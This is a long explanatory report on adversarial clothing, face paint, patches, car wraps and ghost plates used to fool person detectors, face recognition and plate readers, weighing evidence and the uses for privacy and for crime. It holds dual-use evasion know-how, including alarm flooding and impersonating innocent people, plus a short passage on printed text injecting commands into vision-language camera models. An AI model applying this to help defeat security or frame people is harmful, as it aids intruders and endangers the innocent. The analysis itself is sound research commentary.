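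Cloth creases when the wearer moves, and every crease changes the pattern that reaches the camera. To account for this, a team from Northeastern University and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab filmed 30 clips, each five to ten seconds long, of a person moving about in a checkerboard shirt, according to Quartz's *Anti-surveillance t-shirts don't fool security cameras*. A checkerboard's corners start at known places, so the team could measure how the cloth had stretched and folded in each frame. They could then apply the same distortions to candidate patterns on a computer. They printed the best pattern on a shirt and filmed ten test clips.

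Biometric Update's *Researchers look for biometric systems' blind spots* reported in 2020 that the printed shirt succeeded against YOLO v2 in 52 to 63 per cent of cases, depending on how the team had computed the pattern. Even the best result would not have prevented the warehouse alarm in the earlier example, because a detector that misses the wearer in 63 per cent of frames still finds them in about eleven out of thirty, and the alarm needs ten. The attack was also white-box. Xue Lin, one of the researchers, told Dazed that it was hard to make the shirt work in the real world because the method assumed "we know everything about the detection algorithm".

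The figures from 2019 and 2020 are out of date. *VFACamou* (2026) introduced its own clothing pattern and compared it with older ones on eight detectors. The Leuven patch succeeded in 0.1 per cent of cases on YOLO v9, the newest of the eight, and in less than 7 per cent on five others. It still worked in 37 per cent of cases on SSD, an old and lightweight design, and in 48 per cent on YOLO v8. How well an old pattern works may therefore depend heavily on which detector a camera uses.

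### Seen from the side and from above

A picture on the chest is hidden when the wearer turns sideways. Hu and colleagues' *Adversarial Texture* (2022) covers the whole garment with a repeating pattern, so whichever part faces the camera contains enough of it to lower the detector's score. The team made T-shirts, skirts and dresses from the printed cloth and tested them on two versions of YOLO and two other detectors.

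Two later teams re-tested the design alongside their own and got very different results. The table shows how often the design hid the wearer from the three detectors that both teams used. The first column of results comes from *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (Zhou, Chan and colleagues, 2025).

| Detector | Tested by Zhou and colleagues | Tested in *VFACamou* |
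|---|---|---|
| YOLO v3 | 80.9% | 12.1% |
| YOLO v8 | 55.0% | 39.4% |
| SSD | 84.0% | 37.3% |

Zhou and colleagues computed the pattern on YOLO v3, which would help it in the first row but not in the third. The two teams also used different scenes, and perhaps different copies of the detectors. Both had a reason to want the older design to look weak, yet it did well in one of the tests. A single success rate for a garment like this would therefore be misleading.

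The height of the camera matters too. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, *Adversarial Texture* hid the wearer in 92 per cent of frames at one extreme of camera angle and 67 per cent at the other. The geometry of their filmed tests implies that they measured the angle from the vertical, so the 67 per cent figure is for a camera that looks steeply down, as many shop cameras do.

A newer camouflage outfit, described in *AdvTiles* (2026), hides the wearer from more angles. In filmed tests indoors and outdoors, its success rate was above 90 per cent at most angles in a full circle around the wearer. An earlier computed camouflage, AdvCaT, did well at some angles and badly at others. Ordinary camouflage had almost no effect, which shows that the computation mattered.

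### Hidden for a whole clip

A pattern that hides its wearer in most frames of a security video may still fail in a few. Zhou and colleagues therefore computed the pattern for a matching shirt, trousers and hat on whole simulated walks, in which the cloth swung and folded as the figure moved. They gave extra weight to the frames in which the detector was most confident. They also printed the outfit and filmed a person wearing it, with the camera 2.5 to 3 metres up and the wearer starting 3 metres away. The directions covered a full circle in steps of 30 degrees, and each clip lasted about three seconds, or 180 frames.

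For YOLO v3, the team reported the average share of frames in which the detector missed the wearer and the share of clips in which it missed the wearer from beginning to end. The second is a percentage of the 48 clips the team filmed for each version of the outfit, so it can be converted to a whole number of clips.

| Version of the outfit | Frames missed | Clips missed throughout |
|---|---|---|
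| Full method | 86.2% | 19 of 48 |
| Computed on single frames, not whole walks | 71.3% | 2 of 48 |
| Computed without simulated cloth movement | 56.6% | 1 of 48 |

The second row is the most useful for judging older claims. The garment hid its wearer in 71 per cent of frames, a better rate than the 2019 shirt achieved, but the wearer went completely undetected in only two of 48 clips.

The 19 clips in the first row are more than chance would produce. If the detector had an independent 86 per cent chance of missing the wearer in each frame, it would practically never miss 180 frames in a row. The outfit must therefore work nearly all the time on some walks and fail repeatedly on others.

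Whether the outfit protects its wearer depends on what triggers the alarm. An alarm triggered by a single detection would have gone off in 29 of the 48 clips. One that needs a detection in a third of frames would usually not have gone off, because the detector found the wearer in only 14 per cent of frames on average. The clips also lasted only three seconds, whereas a shopper or an intruder may be in view for minutes, and the outfit has to keep working all that time.

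The printed outfit worked fairly well against four detectors that the team had not used to design it, which missed the wearer in 63 to 84 per cent of frames. But the team simulated only a standard-size man, and the clips only show how the outfit performs at close range.

*Ethical Testing in the Real World*, a review of physical attacks on systems that detect or recognise people, had already criticised such narrow tests in 2020. It covered patterned hats, clothing and glasses. Its researchers wanted future tests to vary the wearers' height, weight and body shape and to include people with mobility aids (VentureBeat, 2020). Without that variety, nobody can say whether a pattern that works on one slim man will also work on a heavier woman or somebody in a wheelchair.

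### Plain clothes and heat cameras

The patterns were still conspicuous, and they did not work against thermal cameras, which record heat and do not register a printed pattern. A site with both ordinary and thermal cameras could still detect the wearer at night.

*Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a garment designed to fool detectors on both ordinary and thermal cameras. The paper appeared at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, in June 2026. The garment looks like a black T-shirt until the wearer switches on a heating layer. Within 50 seconds, the heat makes the black surface transparent and reveals a coloured pattern that fools detectors on ordinary cameras. The warm areas form a second pattern that fools detectors on thermal cameras.

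The team tested four public detectors, YOLO v3, YOLO v5, Faster R-CNN and DETR, after further training each one on pictures of pedestrians. They filmed people in a lift, a room, a shopping mall and a street, and reported success above 80 per cent. Their measure counts only people the detector finds without the pattern, so people it would have missed anyway do not inflate the result. The team did not report how many people wore the shirt.

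In the team's digital tests, the pattern succeeded in only 38 to 54 per cent of cases on one set of ordinary photographs, compared with 80 to 89 per cent on one set of thermal images. Printing usually weakens a pattern, so a success rate above 80 per cent in filmed tests with ordinary cameras is surprising. The researchers printed only their ten best patterns, which may explain some of the improvement.

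The shirt works at viewing angles up to 35 degrees, whereas the earlier *AdvTiles* reported success nearly all the way round. Beyond 30 metres, the coloured pattern becomes too small and blurred to work, and ordinary cameras detect the wearer again, though thermal cameras still do not.

*Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) is the best-controlled of the newer tests with heat cameras. Five volunteers appeared in groups of two to four. Some wore clothing with the computed pattern, while others wore ordinary clothes, wore clothes with a random pattern, or carried an earlier kind of patch. The computed clothing evaded several detectors that combine visible and thermal images. The random pattern is a good control because a garment with odd thermal properties might confuse a detector whatever the pattern.

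### What shoppers can buy

Neither Long and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues reported testing their clothes on a commercial security camera running its own software. The clearest consumer test is Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*. The reviewer set a camera from Imou, a brand popular in Europe, to send a phone alert whenever it detected a human, then walked past it, first in ordinary clothes and then in garments from several makers.

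All four products from Yelo Pomelo and every garment from AntiAI Clothing got her past without an alert. In 2019, Heikki Huttunen, a machine-learning researcher in Finland, had told Quartz that he did not think any design then on sale could fool current systems.

She then tried a webcam program that estimates body pose, and the clothes failed to fool it. Such programs look for the arrangement of the head, limbs and joints, which a pattern that lowers a detection box's score need not disrupt. All the results come from one reviewer and one camera model. She compared the garments with ordinary clothes but not with an equally loud shirt that lacked a computed pattern, so the colours alone may explain part of their success.

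The review also covered Cap_able, a fashion label founded by Rachele Didero that sells garments for up to $770, but it doesn't report how the clothes performed on the Imou camera. The label tests its designs on YOLO. According to the Israeli news site Srugim, clothes from Cap_able and similar brands may lead software to classify a person as an animal or an object. That could prevent an alarm that responds only to people from going off, but a tracker that follows every moving object might still follow the wearer.

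Simon Weckert, an artist in Berlin, has made a Hawaiian shirt called Digital Camouflage. According to PetaPixel's *This Hawaiian Shirt Tricks AI Surveillance Cameras Into Thinking You're Not Human*, he had one AI system generate designs and tested them on a detector until one fooled it. The detector was again YOLO, and the article doesn't mention the shirt fooling any camera in service. Weckert thinks that the strong colour changes dominate the network's early stages while the overlapping shapes break up the body's outline. This is plausible, but trial and error finds a pattern that works without establishing why it works.

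### Thirty-one million tests and a Toyota

The largest project of this kind is noRecognition, by Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity specialist in Kansas City. His software generates a pattern, tests it on a detector, adjusts it and tests it again. By August 2026 he had run about 31 million tests, all of them digital, and said he could beat all 11 open-source algorithms in his collection.

Press accounts differ on what those 11 are. Cluley (2026), in *An "invisible" car?*, wrote that they include the software behind Flock's plate readers, Axon's police body cameras and Clearview AI's face recognition. TechSpot described them more cautiously as software used in systems associated with those companies. If they are only similar public models, success against them may be weak evidence that the companies' products can be fooled, as with the sign attacks that failed on real cars.

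hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a summary of the project's own research, lists five person detectors, four face detectors and two face-recognition models. One of the person detectors comes from the firmware of a commercial surveillance camera, which makes it much better evidence than a public model. In simulation, clothes fully covered in the pattern hid the wearer from it in 148 of 240 trials, or 61.7 per cent. On the public YOLO v5 the figure was 90 per cent. The project also compares each pattern with a plain black garment of the same size, which many academic teams do not.

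So "beating" a detector does not mean hiding from it every time, and beating all 11 does not mean that one shirt does so. Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* that a single model was "a solved problem for me". He is still searching for one pattern that works on many models at once. His crowdfunding campaign, which offered T-shirts, sweatshirts and neck gaiters, set out to raise $5,000 and had passed $130,000 by the end of August, according to Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*

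Swearingen's only public test on a deployed product involved a car. At the Def Con hacking conference in Las Vegas in August 2026, he and the video producers Donut Media drove a 2009 Toyota Yaris wrapped in one of his patterns past a live Flock camera. Cluley reported that the camera recorded the car but its detection software logged nothing. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell* (2026) pointed out that this was a single test.

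A Donut Media video released a few weeks later showed weaker results. According to Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), the system was more than 90 per cent confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle. It still detected the car when the pattern covered the bodywork, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team had covered the windows too.

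The video shows that a wrapped car can defeat a Flock camera, but not how much the computed pattern contributed. Hiding a car's windows makes it harder for any detector to recognize as a car, and nobody reported a test with a plain wrap over the same surfaces. On stop signs, a plain white square had most of the effect of a computed patch. A driver who cannot see out of the side windows also endangers everybody nearby.

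It is unclear what the camera keeps when its software fails. Swearingen said it saves no photograph if the software's confidence is below 75 per cent. Data from the camera that hackers took down suggest that it takes 28 to 100 pictures whenever something moves into view and only then looks for the parts worth keeping. If both accounts are right, the camera photographs a wrapped car and then discards the pictures, which would leave nothing for an investigator to find later. The Yaris kept its number plate uncovered because hiding a plate is illegal.

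### Patterns that people notice and companies copy

Most of these patterns are conspicuous, because faint ones rarely keep working when distance, angle and light change. Long and colleagues say that such high-contrast designs easily attract human attention and are impractical in everyday life. Carscoops says the Yaris would be easy to pick out of a line-up of a million cars.

A bright pattern can leave the wearer worse off than a grey coat would. A guard watching the screen will look at the brightest shirt, and if the detector succeeds in some frames, the search tool can store an unusually good description. Flock says that its system identifies vehicles by colour and decals as well as by make and model, so a patterned car that one camera misses may be very easy to find through the others. Each of Swearingen's garments carries a pattern made for a single person. This makes it harder to train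 detectors against them, but anyone who links a pattern to its buyer once can recognise that buyer again.

Zhou and colleagues started from photographs of ordinary garments so that the finished clothes would pass as fashion. The heated T-shirt hides its pattern until the wearer wants it to show. Neither team reported asking passers-by whether they noticed anything unusual.

A camera company can also defeat a published pattern by photographing people wearing it, labeling them as people and training the detector on the pictures until the pattern no longer works. Huttunen thought in 2019 that this would take a few days at most. Srugim noted that updating the software on millions of installed cameras is slower and more expensive. A designer who can get hold of the new detector can always compute a new pattern against it.

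For this reason Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns off the internet, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking how well they work. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, worries in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) that such clothing is "mostly security theater". He argues that nobody should trust it without serious testing, and that even tested clothing may stop working when the software changes. The wearer would not know, because the shirt looks the same and the camera gives no sign of whether it has detected them.

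### Privacy, or cover for offenders

Swearingen began the project after he felt uneasy about attending a protest where cameras might track the participants, TechSpot reported. He calls privacy a fundamental right and wants to let people "opt out of being tracked". Didero told the Mozilla reviewer that Cap_able focuses on technology that collects biometric data in real time because she considers it the most harmful to human rights. The argument for such clothing is strongest where the law gives people no other way to refuse, such as when pedestrians cannot ask to be left out of a street camera's search index.

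Long and colleagues also present their shirt as privacy protection, citing the spread of AI surveillance to about 78 countries. But a garment that hides a person from ordinary and thermal detectors would clearly be useful to soldiers too, and several of the researchers work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science.

People who build or test detection systems tend to stress the security risk. Wiebe Van Ranst, one of the Leuven researchers, told SecurityInfoWatch that "one should not blindly trust a detection pipeline in security-critical applications". Abe Garza and David Chambers of the Southwest Research Institute in Texas designed patterns that people can wear or mount on vehicles, and treated them as evidence of a weakness in detection software. Biometric Update discussed their work alongside screening by American border and transport agencies. Srugim warned that offenders could use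 such patterns to avoid detection at sensitive sites.

A shirt that hides its wearer from detectors is more useful to a burglar than to a protest marcher. If it defeats each camera nine times in ten, and the cameras fail independently, a marcher who passes ten cameras of different makes gets past all of them about one time in three. A burglar who has to pass only one succeeds nine times in ten. The burglar can also find out which camera it is and prepare for it, whereas the marcher can't prepare for every camera in a city.

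Clothing that hides people from detectors is most useful to those whom nobody is specifically looking for, because people can still watch the recording. After a burglary, the police have a reason to go through the footage by eye, and they will find somebody in a memorable shirt. Nobody has much reason to watch hours of film to identify a marcher who broke no law, so for that person a failed automatic search may be nearly as good as not appearing at all.

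A shirt with a computed pattern helps an intruder most where nothing but the detector monitors the site and an alert has to arrive while the intruder is still there. Even then, there are simpler ways to defeat a camera, such as approaching from a direction it does not cover.

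## Security cameras and face recognition: missed alarms and false identities

Most places that thieves would target have more than one camera, and many also have guards, locked doors or face recognition software. Whether a marking that fools one detector does any harm depends on how these defences work together.

### The yard, the shop, the casino and the door

At night, a warehouse guard may rely on software to monitor dozens of cameras. If a printed marking hides an intruder from the software, the guard gets no alert and has no reason to check that camera's screen. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports trials in which a detection system drew boxes around volunteers going about normal activities but missed them when they wore printed patches. A door contact or heat-based motion sensor could still raise the alarm, because a printed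 pattern affects neither. Otherwise, the burglar may be seen only on a recording, if there is one, after the theft.

Shop software may count customers or flag anyone who lingers by the razor blades. If it fails to detect a shopper, it will not count or flag them, but staff can still see them.

A watchlist camera compares every face at an entrance with photographs of people the owner wants to keep out, such as banned gamblers at a casino. A guard can reject a false match by comparing the two photographs, but gets no alert if the software misses someone on the list. Human checking therefore corrects false matches much better than missed ones.

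At a door controlled by face recognition, a person the system fails to recognise stays outside. The dangerous markings are those that make the system accept a stranger as an employee. If the door is unattended, the stranger can walk in, and the log records the entry under the name of an employee who was somewhere else.

### Several cameras with the same weakness

Suppose a marking hides its wearer from one camera with a probability of 0.8, and an intruder must pass four cameras to reach a safe. If the cameras fail independently, the chance of getting past all four is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. But a site often buys all its cameras from one supplier, so they may all run the same detector. In that case, a marking that fools one camera will tend to fool the others, and the chance of getting past all four is closer to 0.8.

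How near depends on the site, since even identical cameras differ in height, angle and lighting. Suppose there is an 85 per cent chance that the marking suits the site's detector and, if it does, a 94 per cent chance that it hides the wearer from each camera. A single camera then has about an 80 per cent chance of missing the wearer. The table shows the chance of getting past every camera.

| Cameras on the route | Independent failures | Same detector, different views | All fail together |
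|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.80 |

With these numbers, eight cameras that share a detector protect the safe about as well as three unrelated ones.

There is little evidence on whether real cameras tend to fail at the same time. In *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup*, Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues (2021) connected two cameras to one face recognition system and filmed participants with and without makeup. The system identified participants in 47.57 per cent of frames without makeup, 33.73 per cent with random makeup and 1.22 per cent with computer-designed makeup. One participant with random makeup was recognisable in 3 per cent of frames on one camera and 23.6 per cent on the other, so a second viewpoint helped a lot. With the computer-designed makeup, the figure was zero on both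 cameras. A second camera therefore seems to help more against a weak disguise than a strong one, though the study used only two cameras and tested makeup rather than printed markings.

Repeated checks over time can help the owner more than extra cameras do. An alarm that responds to a single detection, like a car that needs to read a stop sign only once, has a new chance to succeed with each check. Suppose the software checks the yard once a second and the marking works on 95 per cent of checks. If the checks are independent, the intruder has a 5 per cent chance of spending a minute there undetected. If the marking works on 99 per cent of checks, the chance is 55 per cent. Successive checks are not independent, which helps the intruder, as the clips of Zhou and colleagues' outfit showed.

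An owner could set every alarm to respond to a single frame, but this would cause more false alarms. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces about 2.6 million frames a day. If the detector mistakes something for a person in one frame in a million, each camera will cause two or three false alarms a day, and a site with 50 cameras will have about 130. The ten-detection rule from the warehouse example removes nearly all of these if the errors occur in isolated frames, but it also makes hiding easier.

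### Turning a face into numbers

Face recognition adds several steps after detection, which Kilany and Mahfouz (2025) describe in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense strategies*. The software finds the face, then rotates and scales it so that the eyes sit in standard positions. A neural network turns the result into a *vector*, a list of numbers that should come out similar for any two photographs of the same person. The software then compares the new vector *a* with a stored vector *b*:

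$$s(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The similarity *s* is 1 if the two vectors point in exactly the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. If *s* reaches a threshold, the system treats the two faces as the same person. A passport gate compares the traveller's face only with the passport photograph, while a watchlist system compares each face with every photograph on the list.

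In an *evasion* attack, also called dodging, the wearer tries to avoid being recognised. In an *impersonation* attack, the wearer tries to be recognised as a specific other person. Suppose the threshold is 0.4, and a banned gambler scores 0.75 against his own photograph and 0.05 against a casino employee's. To evade the watchlist, he has to bring the 0.75 below 0.4, and his vector can move in any direction as long as it moves far enough. To pass for the employee, he has to raise the 0.05 above 0.4, which requires moving his vector towards the employee's.

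Raising the threshold makes impersonation harder but evasion easier. If the casino raises it to 0.6, the gambler has to lower his similarity score by only a little over 0.15 to evade the watchlist, instead of 0.35.

### Printed glasses and hats

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, printed patterned fronts for spectacle frames at about 22 US cents a pair. Three of the researchers wore them in white-box attacks on two face recognition networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. In frames designed for evasion, the three went unrecognised in 80 to 100 per cent of images, though one of them needed larger frames against the smaller network, which had at first recognised him in every image. He was the only person in its training pictures who wore glasses, and the team suspects that the network had come to associate glasses with him.

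The impersonation results varied much more. The team chose the targets at random, and the table shows how often the network identified the wearer as the target.

| Network | Wearer and target | Success | Success with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | Researcher A as Milla Jovovich | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| 10 people | Researcher B as Researcher C | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| 10 people | Researcher C as Clive Owen | 16.1% | 0% |
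| 143 people | Researcher A as John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | Researcher B as Colin Powell | 16.2% | 0% |
| 143 people | Researcher C as Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

The last column counts only identifications with a confidence above 0.85 for the smaller network or 0.90 for the larger. The team chose these thresholds so that the networks almost never accepted somebody who was not trying to fool them. The thresholds eliminated the weak impersonations but had no effect on the two perfect ones, so success depended mainly on who was imitating whom. That is a problem for a door that admits two hundred employees, because an intruder who knows the network can choose the easiest of them to imitate.

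The researchers posed in a room without outside windows, at a fixed distance and with neutral expressions. They also succeeded in all four impersonations they tried on Face++, a commercial recognition service, but only with altered image files and after training the service themselves on ten people.

Three years later, Komkov and Petiushko (2019), in *AdvHat*, confused ArcFace, then the best public face recognition model, with a printed paper sticker on a hat. The sticker also confused other models. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) lists later designs that use patterned face masks, medical bandages and 3D-printed textures for the face. One mask design was also tested by its inventors on commercial platforms.

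### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, filmed ten people walking towards a camera with a printed grey patch on the forehead. ArcFace, a face-recognition model that is still a standard target for such attacks, misidentified them in 63 to 72 per cent of frames. The older FaceNet, which the team had not used to design the patch, misidentified them in 92 to 99 per cent.

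The FaceNet figure is much less impressive when compared with the team's digital controls. A rectangle without a computed pattern defeated ArcFace on 2.3 per cent of image pairs and FaceNet on 15.9 per cent. A patch showing another person's forehead defeated ArcFace on 5.7 per cent and FaceNet on 68.2 per cent. The computed patch defeated ArcFace on 80.7 per cent and FaceNet on 86.4 per cent. Computing the pattern therefore made a large difference against ArcFace but a much smaller one against FaceNet. The team did not test a commercial system.

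Newer models were also harder to fool in the largest recent test on real faces. For *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues painted patterns on the faces of 20 volunteers, took 1,120 photographs and ran them through ten models. On average, the models correctly matched photographs of the same person 99.5 per cent of the time without paint, 94.9 per cent with a random pattern and 80.2 per cent with the best computed pattern. Two versions of FaceNet fell to 55 and 49 per cent, while five of the ten models stayed above 90. In the team's earlier simulation of the same pattern on AI-generated pictures of painted faces, the average fell to 26.2 per cent, so the simulation greatly exaggerated the paint's effect.

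Several volunteers said Face ID would not unlock their phones while they wore the paint. Borsukiewicz and colleagues think phones may use very strict thresholds, which make evasion easier. Failing to unlock your own phone is only a nuisance, but watchlists also need strict thresholds to keep false matches down.

Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, came closest to testing a product in service. They tested a commercial face recognition camera without knowing anything about its software, and displayed the patterns on a phone held near the face instead of printing them. Five volunteers made 125 attempts with each design. The best design stopped the camera from identifying them in 56 per cent of attempts, compared with 24 to 28 per cent for three earlier designs. A blank screen or a random pattern did not stop it. The camera still detected a face, so a check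 for missing faces would not have revealed the attack. A 56 per cent success rate would give a banned visitor a slightly better than even chance of evading a watchlist, though five people are too few to make the exact figure reliable.

In *Breaking High Confidence*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) tested impersonation attacks on Amazon Rekognition, a commercial cloud service, with its confidence threshold at 99, the recommended setting for law enforcement. The attacks succeeded for more than 92 per cent of identities, with only 100 requests to the service for each. But the researchers submitted image files and used the confidence scores that came back. Somebody standing in front of a casino camera gets no scores and cannot try a hundred faces without attracting attention.

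There appears to be no published test of a printed pattern against a commercial watchlist or face-controlled door in normal use. The evidence on commercial alarm cameras is almost as limited, since the clearest test of patterned clothing involved one reviewer and one home camera.

### What an ordinary mask or photograph does

Borsukiewicz and colleagues concede that covering the face is usually simpler than painting it and gives stronger anonymity. The best figures on covering come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition software. *Face Masks Disrupt Facial Recognition Algorithms, NIST Study Finds* (Security Sales & Integration, July 2020) reported that even the best of 89 pre-pandemic algorithms had error rates of 5 to 50 per cent on masked faces.

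Developers adapted to masks within months. By November, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) had results for 152 algorithms, including 65 new ones. With thresholds that let through at most one impostor in 100,000, the most accurate algorithms failed to match about 0.3 per cent of travellers without masks and about 5 per cent of those with the largest masks, which hide around 70 per cent of the face. Some algorithms that did well on bare faces still failed on 10 to 40 per cent of masked ones.

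A protective mask by itself was therefore a poor disguise against the best software of 2020, and there is no reason to think it works better now. NIST added the masks to existing photographs digitally and did not test eye coverings. The people in the photographs were mostly looking at the camera, as they would at a passport gate but often would not in a crowd.

Masks did not help impersonators when only the new photograph showed one, and false matches usually became slightly rarer. When the stored photograph also showed a mask, most algorithms made 10 to 100 times as many false matches. An office door that uses face recognition would therefore be much less secure if staff wore masks in their stored photographs.

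Face-controlled doors can also check for spoofing, which means showing the camera something other than a real, uncovered face. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 spoofing attempts of nine types. The algorithms worked from images alone, without depth sensors or asking people to blink. The table shows the share of each type of attempt that the best algorithm for that type missed when it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest users.

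| What the camera was shown | Aim | Missed by the best algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph or screen, edges visible | Impersonation | 0% |
| Photograph or screen filling the view | Impersonation | 0.5% |
| Flexible silicone mask | Impersonation | 0% |
| Protective face mask | Evasion | 0% |
| Flexible silicone mask | Evasion | 5% |
| Undisclosed type | Evasion | 62% |

No single product achieved all of these results, because the best algorithm differed from type to type. NIST names only the types that several developers detect well, so outsiders cannot tell whether computed patterns were among those that were hard to detect. A face mask scores 0 per cent here because software easily detects it. An entry system at a door can then prompt the person to take the mask off, but a street camera can't.

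An ordinary printed photograph can be dangerous in a place that spoof detection is not designed to check. Ibsen, Ide and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems*, studied T-shirts printed with a human face, which border authorities had already identified as a possible threat. Their database contains 1,608 recordings of 100 shirts. Three face detectors found the printed face in more than 99 per cent of cases, but found the wearer's real face in only 7.6 per cent when it was covered. In an earlier study of the same shirts, two recognition systems accepted the printed face as the target person about 99 per cent of the time. The shirts need no computed pattern, because the network is working as intended when it recognises the printed face.

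Five existing spoof detection methods did poorly on the shirts, and the best still had an error rate of about 12.5 per cent. Ibsen and colleagues then added a simple check that compares the top of the box around the person with the top of the lowest face in the picture, since a face on a shirt is further from the top of the box than a real one. The check separated every shirt from every honest user in the database. It assumes that only one person is in view, as at an automated border gate, and that the person detector works, but a computed pattern on the same shirt might fool the detector. A border guard nearby could also notice a traveller who hides their face and presents their chest to the camera.

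### Alarm floods and the wrong person

Markings that make a system report people who are not there can also get an intruder past a guard. Suppose markings put up along a site's fence cause 130 false alerts a night. If, after a week, the guard is checking only one alert in four, a burglar who wears no marking has a 75 per cent chance of going unnoticed, even though the detector correctly reports the burglar. The markings do not even need to be there on the night of the burglary if the guard is already used to ignoring alerts.

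A poster of a person is a weak way to overwhelm guards with false alarms, because a guard can take it down. Some owners will instead set the software to ignore that stretch of fence, which leaves a blind spot until someone changes the setting back. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that used printed markings to flood a staffed control room with alarms, so any estimate of how quickly guards would stop responding is a guess.

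A watchlist system can produce many false matches even when nobody is attacking it. Suppose a station compares 50,000 visitors a day with a list of 10,000 people. At one false match in 100,000 comparisons, the rate in NIST's mask tests, the system would produce about 5,000 false matches a day. Reducing that to five a day would require a rate of one in 100 million. A match threshold strict enough to achieve that would also make it easier for people on the list to evade recognition.

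A false match can also hurt the person it names. Sharif and colleagues suggested that an attacker might confuse the police by making several distant cameras "detect" her in different places at once. An attacker could also impersonate an innocent person to place that person at a crime. The risk to the innocent person is small if a guard responds at once and meets the person wearing the marking, but it grows if the police later treat the log as proof of who was there. Comparing the recording with the named person should reveal the mistake, but that check can fail. In January 2020, police in the Detroit area arrested Robert Williams for a shop theft he had not committed, after software matched a blurry still from the shop's camera to his driving licence photograph. No marking was involved, but a deliberate false match would put an innocent person in the same position.

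### Cameras that write descriptions

Some newer camera services pass their pictures to a vision-language model, which describes the scene or decides whether to send an alert. Such a model might follow a printed sentence as a command, as drones and robots did in experiments, or accept a printed label as true. No published test from 2026 appears to have tried printed text on such a commercial service, so the evidence comes from tests of the models alone.

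*Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites the SCAM benchmark, which tested 99 vision-language models on pictures containing misleading words. Their accuracy fell by 26 per cent on average, and text that the researchers added digitally misled them about as well as real handwriting. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, found that models differ greatly in how easily text in an image misleads them, and concluded that no single defence will suit them all. A buyer who does not know which model a camera service uses therefore learns little from tests of other models.

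If misleading text worked on such a service, the guard might get a harmless description instead of an alert, and a later search for "person climbing fence" would find nothing. The recording would still show the climber and the misleading text.

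## Number plates: evading and deceiving plate readers

A *licence plate reader* photographs passing cars, converts each plate number to text and stores it with the time and place. Americans usually call the system ALPR and the British call it ANPR. Toll authorities use the records to send bills, and police use them to trace cars. The software also checks each number against a *hot list* of plates that police are looking for and alerts officers to any match.

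A driver who keeps a plate out of this record avoids the toll and is harder to trace after a crime. If the software stores a wrong number, the owner of the car with that number may get the bill or a visit from the police.

### Finding the plate, then reading it

A plate reader works in two stages. A detector finds the plate in the picture, then a second network estimates the probability of every letter and digit at each position on the plate. The software normally keeps the most likely character for each position. If the detector misses the plate, the second network has nothing to read. If dirt or a printed pattern makes the network read a 7 as a 2, the software stores a number that belongs to a different car.

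One wrong character spoils the whole reading. If the software reads each character correctly with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, it reads all *n* characters correctly with probability

$$P=p^{n}$$

If plate-reading software reads each character correctly with probability *p*, and errors are independent, it reads a whole seven-character plate correctly with probability *p*⁷. A *p* of 0.99 gives 0.93. If a marking lowers *p* to 0.87, the result is 0.38, so the software reads about 60 per cent fewer plates correctly even though it still gets nearly nine characters in ten right. In practice, glare or dirt often affects several characters at once, so errors cluster and the loss is smaller than the formula predicts.

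Making a plate reader mistake a plate for a specific different number is much harder, because the marking must cause certain characters to be misread as specific others without affecting the rest.

Plate readers also make mistakes when nobody has altered the plate. Flock Safety, the largest American supplier, claims that its cameras accurately capture 93% of plates, according to the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026). The institute, a law firm that represents residents suing two cities over their cameras, applies that rate to Flock's 20 billion readings a month and estimates well over a billion errors. That estimate may be too high, because the other 7% could include plates that the software did not read at all. The institute is more convincing about the causes of errors, which include dirt, plate holders and similar characters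 such as 0 and O.

### Covers and ghost plates

Most people who want to defeat a plate reader make the plate unreadable with tape, a tinted cover, a spray or a gadget that flips it out of sight. The best-known method in Britain is the *ghost plate*. The Department for Transport's *Crackdown on illegal number plates with new government funded roads policing team*, published in September 2026, defines it as a plate with a transparent film that makes the registration undetectable to cameras.

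Many plate cameras light the plate with infrared, which people can't see, and photograph the reflection. A ghost plate looks normal in daylight but disrupts that reflection. Greater Manchester Police told the College of Policing, the professional body for British officers, that infrared cameras do not read such plates correctly. Ghost plates therefore fool the camera but not passers-by, as computed patterns are meant to, without requiring any computation.

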